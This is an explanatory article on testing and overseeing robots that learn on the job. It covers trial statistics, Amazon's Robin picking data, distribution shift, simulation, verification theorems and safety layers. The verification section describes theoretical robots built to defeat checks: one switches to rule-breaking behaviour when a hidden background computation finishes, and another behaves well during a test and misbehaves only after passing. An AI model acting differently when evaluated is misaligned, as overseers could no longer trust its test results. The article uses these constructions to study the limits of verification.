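# Robots that learn on the job: what testing and human oversight can and cannot establish

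## How robots learn on the job, and what it means to predict them

When a robot learns on the job, its control program keeps changing in response to experience from its work. For decades, most factory robots worked behind fences and repeated hand-programmed motions, so an engineer who tested one could reasonably assume that, apart from wear, it would be the same machine months later. A robot that learns may behave differently after it has passed its test. The people who certify it, watch over it or work next to it still need to predict its behavior, though they need to predict different things.

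### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A robot that learns on the job changes its policy, the learned program that turns what it sences, such as camera images and joint positions, into its next movement or short run of movements. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on learning after deployment, defines a policy more exactly as a map from the machine's internal summary of everything that has happened so far to a probability distribution over actions. So the robot can move differently in two scenes that look identical to a bystander, either because the policy picks its action at random from that distribution or because something earlier differed.

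In imitation learning, a person shows the robot how to do a task, and a training program adjusts the policy until it reproduces the demonstrated action in each situation. This lets people who cannot program teach robots. However, *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) cites an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human demonstration, but moved its hand quite differently from the human because its grip and hand structure were different. Even if an engineer has judged a demonstration safe, the robot's learned movement may therefore still need to be judged.

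Reinforcement learning does not need examples of the correct action. The robot tries actions, a reward signal scores the results, and training shifts the policy towards actions that earned more. The reward can be very simple. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their robots 1 for an attempt that ended in success and 0 for any other. This method can use failures and half-finished recoveries, from which pure imitation learns little. However, as Eder and colleagues note, a robot finds out which actions are bad partly by performing them, which can endanger people nearby.

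### The loop in one warehouse

Amazon's Robin robots are a good running example because their engineers published numbers. A Robin arm stands over a conveyor belt, lifts packages one at a time from a pile with an eight-cup suction tool, and sets each on a small mobile robot. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system chooses each pick. Software identifies the individual packages in the camera image and proposes candidate picks, each consisting of a contact point, a tool angle and a set of cups to switch on. A learned model then estimates each candidate's chance of success from factors such as the package's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of cups that will touch it. The arm carries out the highest-ranked candidate that passes a collision check.

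That is simpler than either imitation or full reinforcement learning, since the model learns from the recorded outcome of each pick taken on its own. The loop around it is the same one that more ambitious systems use:

1. Deploy. The arms work with the current version.
2. Collect. Each pick leaves a record: the images, the depth data, and whether the package arrived.
3. Retrain. The engineers assembled about 395,000 recorded picks from hundreds of work cells, with extra failures added because failures are rare.
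4. Redeploy. A new ranking method goes out to the fleet, after a comparison with the old one.

Li and colleagues compared the methods with A/B tests, in which a small share of the fleet's picks goes to each method over the same period. The best hand-written ranking rule succeeded in 92.28% of about 1.16 million picks, and the best learned ranking in 93.73% of a similar number. This difference matters because the fleet handles up to 6 million packages a day, according to *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023). *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports a newer model that adjusts the candidate picks themselves. Over more than 2 million picks in test cells, it cut failures by 20% compared with a hand-designed way of proposing picks.

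Li and colleagues' results on retraining with fresh data are mixed, though they conclude that it helps. They score a model by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful pick above a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On picks near the centre of the package, a model trained on older data scored 0.725 and one trained on newer data scored 0.755. On picks spread over the whole package, the two did about equally well (0.807 for older data and 0.802 for newer, with overlapping error ranges). The newer training set was also much larger, about 395,000 picks against 230,000, so the gain on centred picks may be due as much to the amount of data as to its freshness.

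A robot that learns from its own work has data only on the actions it took. The arms had historically aimed for package centres, so the records contained little data on other spots. In another comparison, the engineers replaced about 41,000 of the 395,000 training examples with picks from anywhere on the package, and the score on picks spread across the package rose from 0.802 to 0.848.

### Frozen, gated and continuous

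Any robot that learns on the job runs on two timescales, which *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) describes as a fast loop and a slow loop. In the fast loop, which lasts milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts and its policy stays fixed. Experience changes the policy in the slow loop, over hours to months. The important question for testing is how those changes reach the working robot.

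A frozen policy is one that the developer trains, releases and then leaves unchanged. With gated updates, a new version replaces the old one only after passing stated checks. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) presents the RoboSAPIENS research project, which plans such a gate for robots that adapt themselves. After the software works out a change, an extra step tests it in simulation and, where necessary, in experiments on the robot before it takes effect. A separate checker then monitors the robot as it works, because the assumptions behind the approval could turn out to be wrong.

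In continuous learning, the robot starts using each new version of its model immediately. *Picking a Conveyor Clean by an Autonomously Learning Robot* (2015) describes an early, clear case in which a picking robot retrained its model after every 100 attempts and used the result on the following picks. In another experiment, it retrained every 10 seconds. Current systems often pool the experience of many robots to improve a shared policy, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026).

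Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a company preprint without peer review, propose limiting a robot's independence according to how it is updated. Frozen and gated robots could earn the most independence, robots that learn on site less, and robots that learn from a whole fleet the least, unless each site gates the updates. No trial data support the specific limits. The need for limits is easier to accept, because a robot that learns on site may behave differently a month after its assessment.

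Most robots at work in 2026 either stay fixed after deployment or change only when developers release an update. Nguyen and colleagues say this of humanoids, and Behdin and colleagues say it of reinforcement learning generally. Under what Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix", developers freeze the policy and retrain it once performance has slipped. Much factory equipment is less advanced. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* the Forrester analyst Paul Miller describes most automation in factories and logistics as either remote-controlled or following a laborious fixed program. These accounts agree, but they are informed judgements rather than counts of robots in use.

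The exceptions come mostly from companies describing their own products. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) covers robots that learn on a single pilot line in a factory. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, reports that robots from Walden Robotics have worked full production shifts alongside people since May, and quotes a co-founder saying they "continuously learn from deployment". That phrase could equally describe tested monthly releases or a policy that changes during the workday, and the difference is large for anyone assessing the robot.

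### What changes after release

The argument for letting robots learn at work is that their circumstances change. Nguyen and colleagues sort these changes into four groups, which can be illustrated with a robot arm at a conveyor belt. The world changes, for example when a retailer switches from boxes to soft padded bags. The robot's body changes as parts wear, and Li and colleagues traced a sizeable portion of Robin's failed picks to causes that their model had no data on, such as degraded suction cups. Knowledge goes out of date, for example when a new package type appears after the software that labels package types was built. And the required skills change when the site wants the arm to do something extra, such as turning each label upwards.

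Behdin and colleagues add another cause, the robot's own behaviour. An arm that takes the easy packages first changes the pile it faces next. Li and colleagues count this as a benefit, because removing the easy packages uncovers the hard ones. It also means a new policy creates some of its own operating conditions (the mix of objects, places, people and tasks a robot meets in use). When those conditions differ from the ones in training or testing, engineers call it distribution shift.

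### Three meanings of "predictable"

Someone who calls a robot predictable may mean any of three things. An engineer may mean that the failure rate has a known upper limit. A supervisor, who watches one or more robots and can stop, correct or take over from them, wants to see a particular failure coming in time to act. A coworker, who works near or with the robot but isn't in charge of it, needs to know where the arm will go next. Eder and colleagues argue that a robotic coworker has to meet expectations that people bring from working with each other. For example, people will expect a robot with a head and eyes to look at the task it is doing.

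Engineers can estimate how often Robin will fail even though a supervisor can't tell which pick will fail. In a test of roughly 90,000 picks, the learned ranking failed 3.8% of the time, a precise estimate for those conditions. Models built to predict individual failures, using every measurement available to them, scored at best 0.758 on centred picks. This means that when comparing a failed pick with a successful one, they rated the failed pick more likely to succeed about a quarter of the time. A person watching the arm would have little evidence of an impending failure if the cause was a worn suction cup hidden against the cardboard.

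When a new version has been live for only ten minutes, nobody can put a useful limit on its failure rate yet. But a supervisor who sees a heavy box hanging from two suction cups, one of them peeling away, can still press stop before the box drops. This kind of prediction doesn't require a long record, but the failure must give visible warning and leave enough time to respond.

The coworker's kind of prediction can also stand alone. If the arm always swings from belt to mobile robot along the same path at the same speed, a person beside it knows where to keep their hands, even if nobody knows how often it drops things or when it will drop the next one. The reverse case is more awkward, because an improvement can cause it. Under one of the hand-written rules that Li and colleagues tested, the arm went for whichever package lay highest, which anyone could pick up by watching for a few minutes.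 The learned ranking weighs many measurements together and sometimes passes over the top package for a flatter one nearer the middle of the belt. Success rose from 92.24% to 93.73%, while the next movement presumably became harder to guess. (The study measured packages and not people, so the loss to a coworker is an inference.)

These needs also have different remedies. More trials help the engineer, but a warning is more useful to the supervisor. *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) describes one such warning, in which Nomagic's warehouse robots call for human assistance when they get stuck. Neither more trials nor a call for assistance lets a coworker know which way the arm is about to swing.

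### What a test is evidence of

Engineers check a machine in two ways. Verification checks whether the machine meets a written specification, for instance that the arm never exceeds a set speed while a sensor detects a person. Validation gathers evidence that the machine does what its users need in its intended use. A robot can pass verification and fail validation if the specification left something out. Engineers traditionally do both before release, but they can also run checks at runtime, while the robot is working. Eder and colleagues explain that learning creates a need for runtime checks because the traditional methods assume that assessors have the system in its final form and can foresee all the conditions it will meet. A robot that learns on the job is designed to keep changing after release, so the first assumption is false and the second is hard to believe.

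A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Write p(v, c) for the failure rate of policy version v under operating conditions c. A test before release estimates p(old, test). What the owner of an updated robot wants to know some months later is p(new, now), and the gap between them splits into two parts:

p(new, now) − p(old, test) = [p(new, now) − p(old, now)] + [p(old, now) − p(old, test)]

The first bracket is the effect of the update and the second is the effect of changed conditions. Freezing the policy sets the first to zero but doesn't change the second, so a frozen robot's performance can still drift away from its test results. An A/B test estimates the first bracket well for the weeks it runs, because both versions face the same stream of packages. The second bracket can be large compared with the gains engineers work to achieve. The learned ranking that succeeded in 96.2% of picks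 in Li and colleagues' 90,000-pick test succeeded in 98% in production, probably because the test let the arm place its tool at random spots on the package, which makes picks harder. Here the change in conditions happened to raise the success rate, and by more than the 1.2 points by which the learned ranking beat the hand-written rule in the same test.

When a robot learns continuously, there is also little evidence about each version of its model. The 2015 conveyor robot replaced its model after every 100 picks, so no version had more than 100 trials.

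People change too, and the formula covers them only in part. They are part of the operating conditions, since a crew that has grown used to an arm may stand closer to it or watch it less. For foresight and anticipation, they also make the predictions. If a coworker has spent six months learning where the arm goes, an update that passes every check on dropped packages can still make that knowledge wrong without anyone telling the coworker.

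## What a number of trials can prove about a fixed robot

A frozen policy is the easiest case to test, because the version tested is the version deployed. Even so, a short run of trials without a failure can leave a high failure rate plausible. Suppose a robot arm completes 20 trials without failing. An arm that fails on half its attempts would do this about one time in a million, so we can safely rule out a failure rate that high. But an arm that fails on one attempt in ten would do it 12% of the time, which is too often to rule out that rate.

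### The limit after a clean record

To make this exact, write p for the chance that a trial fails. Assume for now that p is the same in every trial and that no trial affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the largest p that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

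After 20 trials the limit is 13.9%. As n grows it approaches 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure loosens the limit a lot. With one failure in 20 trials, it rises from 13.9% to 21.6%.

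The same arithmetic works for any event that a tester can count, including collisions. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested three policies on a pair of robot arms that flip a pancake and put it on a plate, and recorded whether the robot hit anything. One policy had no collisions in 18 attempts and another had 2 in 17. The first policy could still be the worse of the two, because 18 attempts without a collision only put its collision rate below 15.3%, and the other policy's observed rate was 11.8%.

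Many published robot tests use few trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 learning methods for robot hands. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 papers with a clear count for each reported result, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. These counts are rough because the survey may have missed numbers that the papers do give. Even 10 successes in 10 trials can't rule out that a robot fails a quarter of the time.

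### From trials to hours

Engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ. To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, its maker needs about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so they would need about 3.4 years. The policy has to stay frozen throughout, since an update puts at least some of the evidence in doubt.

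That schedule assumes no dangerous failures. One failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years. A robot that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. At half the permitted failure rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth of it 74%. So the maker needs a robot roughly ten times better than the claim to have a good chance of proving it on time.

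Butler and Finelli made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about systems such as aircraft controls, where the target can be one failure per billion hours. A single machine would need to run for about 340,000 years to show that it met this target. They also argued that engineers could not avoid this testing by having separate teams write several versions of the software and letting the versions vote. The small failure probabilities multiply into a tiny one only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that much independence would take about as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

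Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an observer treats every failure rate as equally plausible before seeing any evidence, then after t hours without a failure, the chance that the machine survives another s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. On this evidence alone, a robot that has worked for a year without a dangerous failure has an even chance of getting through the next year without one.

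Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A company with 10 million death-free miles has shown only that its rate is below 30 deaths per 100 million miles, 27 times the human rate.

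### What other evidence can save

Few engineers rely on trials alone. They may know that an earlier model with the same gripper worked for years, or that the motors are too weak to injure anyone. If such knowledge is reliable, ignoring it means running more trials than necessary. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor include it by stating how probable each failure rate is before the trials, then using the results to update those probabilities.

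The difficulty is that nobody can honestly state a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian methods ask for much less. Suppose the assessor will commit to only one statement, that there is a 90% chance that the dangerous failure rate is at most 0.1 per million hours. Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Here that means putting the 90% exactly at 0.1 per million and the remaining 10% just above the limit of one per million. Write θ for the 90%, a for the rate of 0.1 per million and b for the limit. After T failure-free hours, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least

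θe^(−aT) / [θe^(−aT) + (1 − θ)e^(−bT)]

This passes 95% after about 830,000 hours. That cuts the demonstration for the fleet of 100 robots from 3.4 years to just over 11 months.

The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence. At 80% instead of 90%, the fleet needs two years. At 50%, it needs 3.3 million hours, more than the ordinary calculation requires. The two results aren't quite equivalent, because the ordinary 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this robot. Trials also can't support a claim stricter than the one the assessor started with. Because the worst case places the 90% confidence at exactly 0.1 per million, no amount of failure-free running gives any confidence that the rate is as low as 0.05.

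So the method is useful mainly where a strong design argument exists, and a learned policy usually lacks one. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can work out from first principles whether a change to such a policy's training data or network will help, so developers have to measure the effect. A 90% confidence in one failure per ten million hours would be very hard to defend for such a policy, but easier to defend for a simple mechanism that cuts the motor power.

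### Telling two policies apart

More often, developers want to know whether one policy is better than another. This comparison avoids the problem of very rare events, but it still takes more trials than most laboratories run.

Take two policies that succeed 60% and 70% of the time. If each gets n trials, chance variation gives the measured difference a standard error (its typical distance from the true difference) of

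√[(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n]

With 50 trials per policy, the standard error of the measured difference is 9.5 percentage points, about as large as the true 10-point difference between the policies. By the usual convention, a developer declares a winner only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. Under that rule, an experiment with 50 trials per policy would find the better policy only about 18% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, the developer needs enough trials to make the true difference about 2.8 standard errors. The standard formula gives 356 trials per policy.

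A warehouse fleet can easily run enough trials. When Amazon compared hand-written and learned ranking for its Robin arms, the two methods differed by under 1.5 points. By the same calculation, about 4,900 picks per method would have been enough, and the engineers had more than a million. Collecting enough trials is much harder for a laboratory with one arm and a person who resets the table after every attempt.

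Matched trials, in which both policies face the same starting arrangements, make policies easier to compare because differences in difficulty between arrangements cancel out. Only the arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference in success rate takes 57 matched pairs, assuming that one policy succeeds and the other fails on 30% of arrangements. On the same assumption, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 230 pairs. Abuelsamen acknowledges that the 30% is a guess, because papers don't report how often this happens.

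### How careful laboratories test

Besides the problem of small samples, testers can bias the results without meaning to. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup over the table, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two called it a failure and one a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour define success in writing beforehand, and that someone else do the scoring. They also recommend alternating the policies within one session without telling the scorer which is running.

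The Toyota Research Institute followed this approach on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). The researchers tested whether a policy pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, then tuned to one task, beats a policy trained on that task alone. For each task, policy and test condition, they ran 50 trials on real robots and normally 200 in simulation. For each bundle of real trials, an operator recreated one starting arrangement by matching the live camera view to a stored picture, then ran every policy from it in random order without knowing which was which. A separate group rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 real trials, some of them from earlier rounds, and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of the rechecked trials.

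The tuned policies did better overall when the researchers pooled results across tasks, but the comparison on individual tasks was often unclear even with this many trials. Under normal simulated conditions, the tuned policy was distinguishably better on only 3 of 16 familiar tasks, though the policies may still have differed on the other 13.

A factory owner also can't tell from these results how reliable the robot will be. The Toyota researchers made their tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that level. Their uncertainty ranges also apply only to the trained copy of each policy that they tested. Training the same policy again on the same data might produce a copy that does better or worse.

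Partial scores can reveal more than success rates. One of the pancake policies in Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and usually failed when lifting the pancake afterwards. In another test, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. When one of them failed, it was mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early. The other picked up the bar every time but sometimes took it to the wrong place. A supervisor would need to watch for different errors with each policy.

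### Stopping early, and ranking many policies

A tester who fixes the number of trials in advance will sometimes continue long after the answer is obvious. But a tester who checks the results as they arrive, and stops when they look good, will too often declare a false winner. Sequential tests solve this with a stopping rule that accounts for the repeated checks.

Snyder and colleagues use a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it by

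1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result)

where each result lies between 0 and 1, and ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much is at stake. With ξ at 0.5, a win for the new policy multiplies the score by 1.5, a loss halves it and a tie leaves it alone. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score doesn't grow on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality then puts the chance that it ever reaches 20 at no more than 1 in 20. The tester can therefore look after every pair and declare the new policy better once the score reaches 20. Eight wins with no losses would be enough. The full method adjusts ξ as it goes, using only earlier results.

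Snyder and colleagues replayed part of the Toyota data to see how many trials this would have saved. The real-robot comparison covered five tasks and 500 trials. STEP, a 2025 sequential test by Snyder's group that uses only success and failure, would have needed 376. The new method, using partial credit for completed steps, would have needed 286. In simulation, STEP would have reduced the number of trials from 2,000 to 1,280, and the new method would have reduced it to 598. Partial credit also distinguished the policies on two real-robot tasks, cutting an apple and clearing up litter, where success rates alone couldn't within 50 trials each.

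These reductions in testing don't carry over to the safety claims above. A sequential test stops early when one policy is clearly ahead, but a maker who wants to show less than one dangerous failure per million hours isn't comparing policies and has to keep testing. Partial credit doesn't help much either, because a robot can hit someone while completing every step of its task.

The number of comparisons grows quickly as policies are added. Seven policies make 21 pairs, and each pair is another chance to be wrong. RoboArena, a shared benchmark, collects comparisons from seven institutions, where evaluators run policies without knowing which is which. It fits a statistical model to the results and publishes a complete ranking. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AnyRank* that such rankings are more definite than the data justify. In one set of seven policies, RoboArena's formula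 gave one order after 2,450 trials and a different one after 5,106. With the 5,106 trials, their own method could establish only that two policies were worse than the rest. It could not order the other five, whose average progress scores were between 40.3% and 45.9%.

AnyRank limits the chance of making any mistake in the whole ranking. It divides a fixed allowance for error among the pairs of policies, and once it settles a pair, it passes that pair's share to the harder ones. In a comparison of four RoboArena policies, this took about half as many real trials as keeping an even split throughout. Close policies are still hard to tell apart, and AnyRank leaves them tied.

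### When trials are not independent

All these calculations treat each trial as independent evidence, but robot trials often aren't independent. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies 25 times each, with five attempts from each of five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. A sixth attempt from one of the easy arrangements would have taught the testers very little about how the policies handle a new arrangement.

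Statisticians describe this with an effective number of trials. If a tester makes m attempts from each arrangement, and the correlation between attempts from the same arrangement is ρ, then n trials are worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With m at 5 and ρ at 0.5, 25 attempts are worth about eight. The effect on a clean record can be severe. Suppose an arm succeeds 20 times, five times from each of four arrangements, and the arrangement completely determines the outcome. The tester has really seen four successes, and the upper limit on the failure rate for new arrangements is 53% instead of 13.9%.

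The number of objects therefore matters more than the number of attempts when the claim is about unfamiliar objects. Abuelsamen calculates that about 93 objects are needed to estimate average success on new objects to within 10 percentage points. In the survey, 40 papers give the number of unseen objects, and half of those used ten or fewer.

Trials can also depend on each other when nobody resets the workspace between them. Someone usually tidies the table between laboratory trials, but a factory robot starts each job with whatever the last one left behind. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), the company Holiday Robotics calculates that a robot with a 95% success rate completes 20 jobs in a row only 36% of the time if the jobs are independent, and that a 99% rate raises this to 82%. But a dropped part may block the next three jobs as well. Failures then come in clusters, with longer stretches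 of success between them, so a run without failures is easier to get and is weaker evidence of a low failure rate. The company built a simulated benchmark of seven industrial tasks around this kind of continuous work but hasn't yet used it to compare policies.

The fleet of 100 robots has the same problem. All of them run the same policy, so if a new shiny tape confuses one, it will probably confuse the others that day. If they all work in similar buildings, 3 million hours may contain far less variety than we would expect from so many hours.

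### When use differs from the test

The other assumption is that the test conditions match the conditions of use. When they don't, the second bracket in the earlier formula gives a limit on how much the failure rate can change.

Let D be the total variation distance between test and use. To find it, take any group of situations, compare the share of the test that it makes up with its share of real use, and look for the group with the largest difference. That difference is D, which runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. Then, for any frozen policy v,

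|p(v, use) − p(v, test)| ≤ D

This is because the worst possible policy would fail in every situation that is more common in use than in the test, and succeed in all the others. Its failure rate would rise by exactly D from the test to use, and no pattern of failures can produce a larger increase.

Suppose a picking arm has passed 299 trials in a row, which puts its failure rate under test conditions below 1%. The warehouse then starts handling soft padded bags, which weren't in the test and make up a tenth of the packages. If nothing else changes, D is 0.1 and the limit on the failure rate rises to about 11%. The arm may handle the bags well, but the trials provide no evidence that it does.

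Even a small difference in conditions is a serious problem for claims about very rare failures. If D is 0.001, the failure rate could rise by as much as one in a thousand, which is a thousand times larger than a claimed rate of one in a million. Nobody can measure D properly for a robot that sees through cameras, because a "situation" includes the lighting, the background and every scratch on the gripper.

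The inequality also works in reverse: if the failure rate changes, the conditions must have changed by at least as much. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four particular starting arrangements. After a reorganisation of the laboratory, it succeeded in 0 of 8 attempts from the same four arrangements. If nothing had changed and the attempts were independent, a difference that large would occur about once in 500 times. Taken at face value, the drop means that D was at least 0.65, even though the shirt started in the same places. The experimenters suspected that conditions had shifted but didn't identify what had changed. They noticed the problem only because they had kept a fixed set of arrangements to repeat, which a warehouse could also do.

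### Simulation and deliberate disturbances

A developer can run thousands of simulated trials overnight, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulator's conditions, which differ from those of real use. Running more trials makes the estimate of the simulator's failure rate more precise without making the simulator more realistic.

Measured agreement between simulation and reality varies widely. Abuelsamen cites a case from AutoEval, a system for automated robot testing, in which one policy succeeded at the same task in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones. In the Toyota study, every policy did better on the real robot than in simulation at two tasks. For one, turning a mug upright, the simulator seems to have ended attempts too soon. The researchers hadn't explained the difference for the other.

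Badithela and colleagues measured how well world models predict a robot's real performance. World models are learned simulators that predict what the robot's cameras would see next. For six general-purpose policies, the correlation between predicted and real performance was only 0.05. It rose to 0.89 for a towel-folding task, after they had tuned a world model on data from the robot. Even these better predictions reduced the number of real trials AnyRank needed to finish the ranking only from 204 to 195.

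Simulation can also help estimate a single policy's success rate if the tester matches some simulated trials to real ones. The tester takes the average result of many simulated runs and corrects it by the average difference between real and simulated results in the matched pairs. This improves on using the real trials alone only if the differences vary less than the real results do. If the policy succeeds about equally often in both settings, the correlation between paired outcomes must be above 0.5. Abuelsamen reports that a method of this kind reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the correlation is high, and not at all when it is near zero. The tester needs real trials to measure the correlation.

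Perturbation tests deliberately change the conditions, for example by moving a camera, dimming the lights or swapping an object for an unfamiliar one. They can reveal differences that normal tests miss. When the Toyota researchers changed the conditions in simulation, the tuned policy was distinguishably better on 10 of 16 familiar tasks, up from 3. In The Colosseum, a benchmark that Abuelsamen describes, single disturbances cut success by between a third and a half, and all of them together cut it by more than three quarters. In another benchmark, the policy that led under matched conditions lost its lead when several conditions changed at once. An owner who chooses a policy from a bench test under fixed conditions may therefore choose the wrong one for a site where conditions vary.

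A perturbation test doesn't give the failure rate in use, because the tester decides how often each disturbance happens. To get from one to the other, someone has to find out how common the disturbances are on site. Suppose an arm fails on 1% of picks in ordinary light and 40% in glare, and that glare affects 5% of the picks at a particular warehouse. The overall failure rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

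About two thirds of the failures come from the glare, so a blind on one window might improve reliability more than another month of training. Glare is also no longer in the unknown part of D, since the tester now has a measured failure rate for it, but disturbances that nobody thought to test remain there.

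## What can be proved without trials: verification and independent safety layers

Engineers can sometimes prove without trials that a robot will never behave in a certain way. A proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, including ones no tester thought to set up, so it can support claims about very rare failures that would take millions of hours to test. But someone has to define the forbidden behavior exactly, and the assumptions have to be true of the real machine. Mathematical results also show that no general method can check all robots this way.

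### Why no checker works for every robot

Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can read an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't apply directly to robots, because it covers programs that take an input and compute an answer. A robot's program runs indefinitely and has to respond to each sensor reading within a fixed time.

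A version for robots comes from van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. They imagine an observer who can read a robot's program and watch it work, and they ask whether the observer can always tell if the robot will keep to a set of rules. To show that no algorithm can do this, they construct an awkward robot:

1. Take a robot that obeys the rules, and a variant of its program that would break them.
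2. While the robot works and obeys the rules, have it simulate some unrelated computer program in the background, 100 steps at a time.
3. If the simulated program ever finishes, switch the robot to the variant.

This robot obeys the rules forever only if the simulated program never finishes. An algorithm that could determine whether any such robot will always obey the rules could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

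The simulation may need more and more memory, but real robots have a limited amount, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give another proof that covers them. Suppose a checker can always tell whether the next message a robot sends to another robot will follow the rules. Someone could then build a robot that runs the checker on a robot of its own kind in the same situation. If the checker predicts a message that follows the rules, the robot sends one that breaks them, and vice versa, so the checker is wrong either way.

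*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) extended the argument to testing. The tester reads the robot's program, steers the robot through a finite test of the tester's choice and then gives a verdict. The robot can defeat the tester by behaving well until the test ends and misbehaving only if it has passed. The proof assumes that the robot can find out the verdict.

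All of these results still apply if the policy is frozen. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann assume robots that don't learn, because a limit that applies to them also applies to robots that do.

### What can still be proved

These theorems are about a single method that works for all robots, and many proofs about particular robots are still possible. If an arm's motor and gears can't physically turn fast enough to move it at more than 1 metre per second, no program can make the motor drive it faster. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also note that the question becomes decidable if both the robot and the rule can be described by finite-state automata, which are machines with a fixed list of possible states. Every real robot is such a machine, but the list is far too long to go through. A controller with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. In practice a designer has to keep the program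 simple enough to analyse, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the allowed programs as one solution.

The 2022 theorem also doesn't apply to rules with a time limit. It covers only rules where behaviour that breaks the rule would still break it if the robot idled for a while first. "Never exceed 1 metre per second in the first hour" isn't such a rule, because a robot that idled for an hour and then exceeded that speed would comply. Over a fixed number of steps, there are also only finitely many possible sequences of sensor readings. Even ten on/off sensors read 100 times give about 10^301 sequences, far too many to check one by one, so verification software has to reason about large groups of them at once.

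The most useful safety rules have the form "never do X". If a robot breaks one, the violation shows in a finite record, such as the first speed reading above the limit. No finite record can prove that a robot has broken the rule "always return the tool eventually", because the robot might still return it tomorrow. The theorems still rule out deciding in advance, for every possible program, whether it will ever do X. But a separate device can measure the speed and limit it without predicting what the program will do. The trick of consulting the checker and doing the opposite doesn't work against such a device, because it acts on the command the policy has already issued.

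Wiedermann and van Leeuwen claim that their results rule out "ethical governors", devices meant to stop robots acting unethically. That may be fair if the device has to recognise unethical behaviour in general, but the claim doesn't extend to a device that only limits speed.

For most learned policies, the practical obstacles to a proof matter more than these theorems. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, says that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle properties that have no mathematical expression. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends concentrating proofs on the parts of a machine whose correct behaviour someone can specify.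 The learned policy can then make mistakes, as long as a verified part can catch the dangerous ones.

### How a safety layer takes control

A safety layer is a separate, simpler mechanism that limits or stops the robot whatever the policy commands. It has to act before the robot does anything forbidden, because a heavy machine can't stop instantly.

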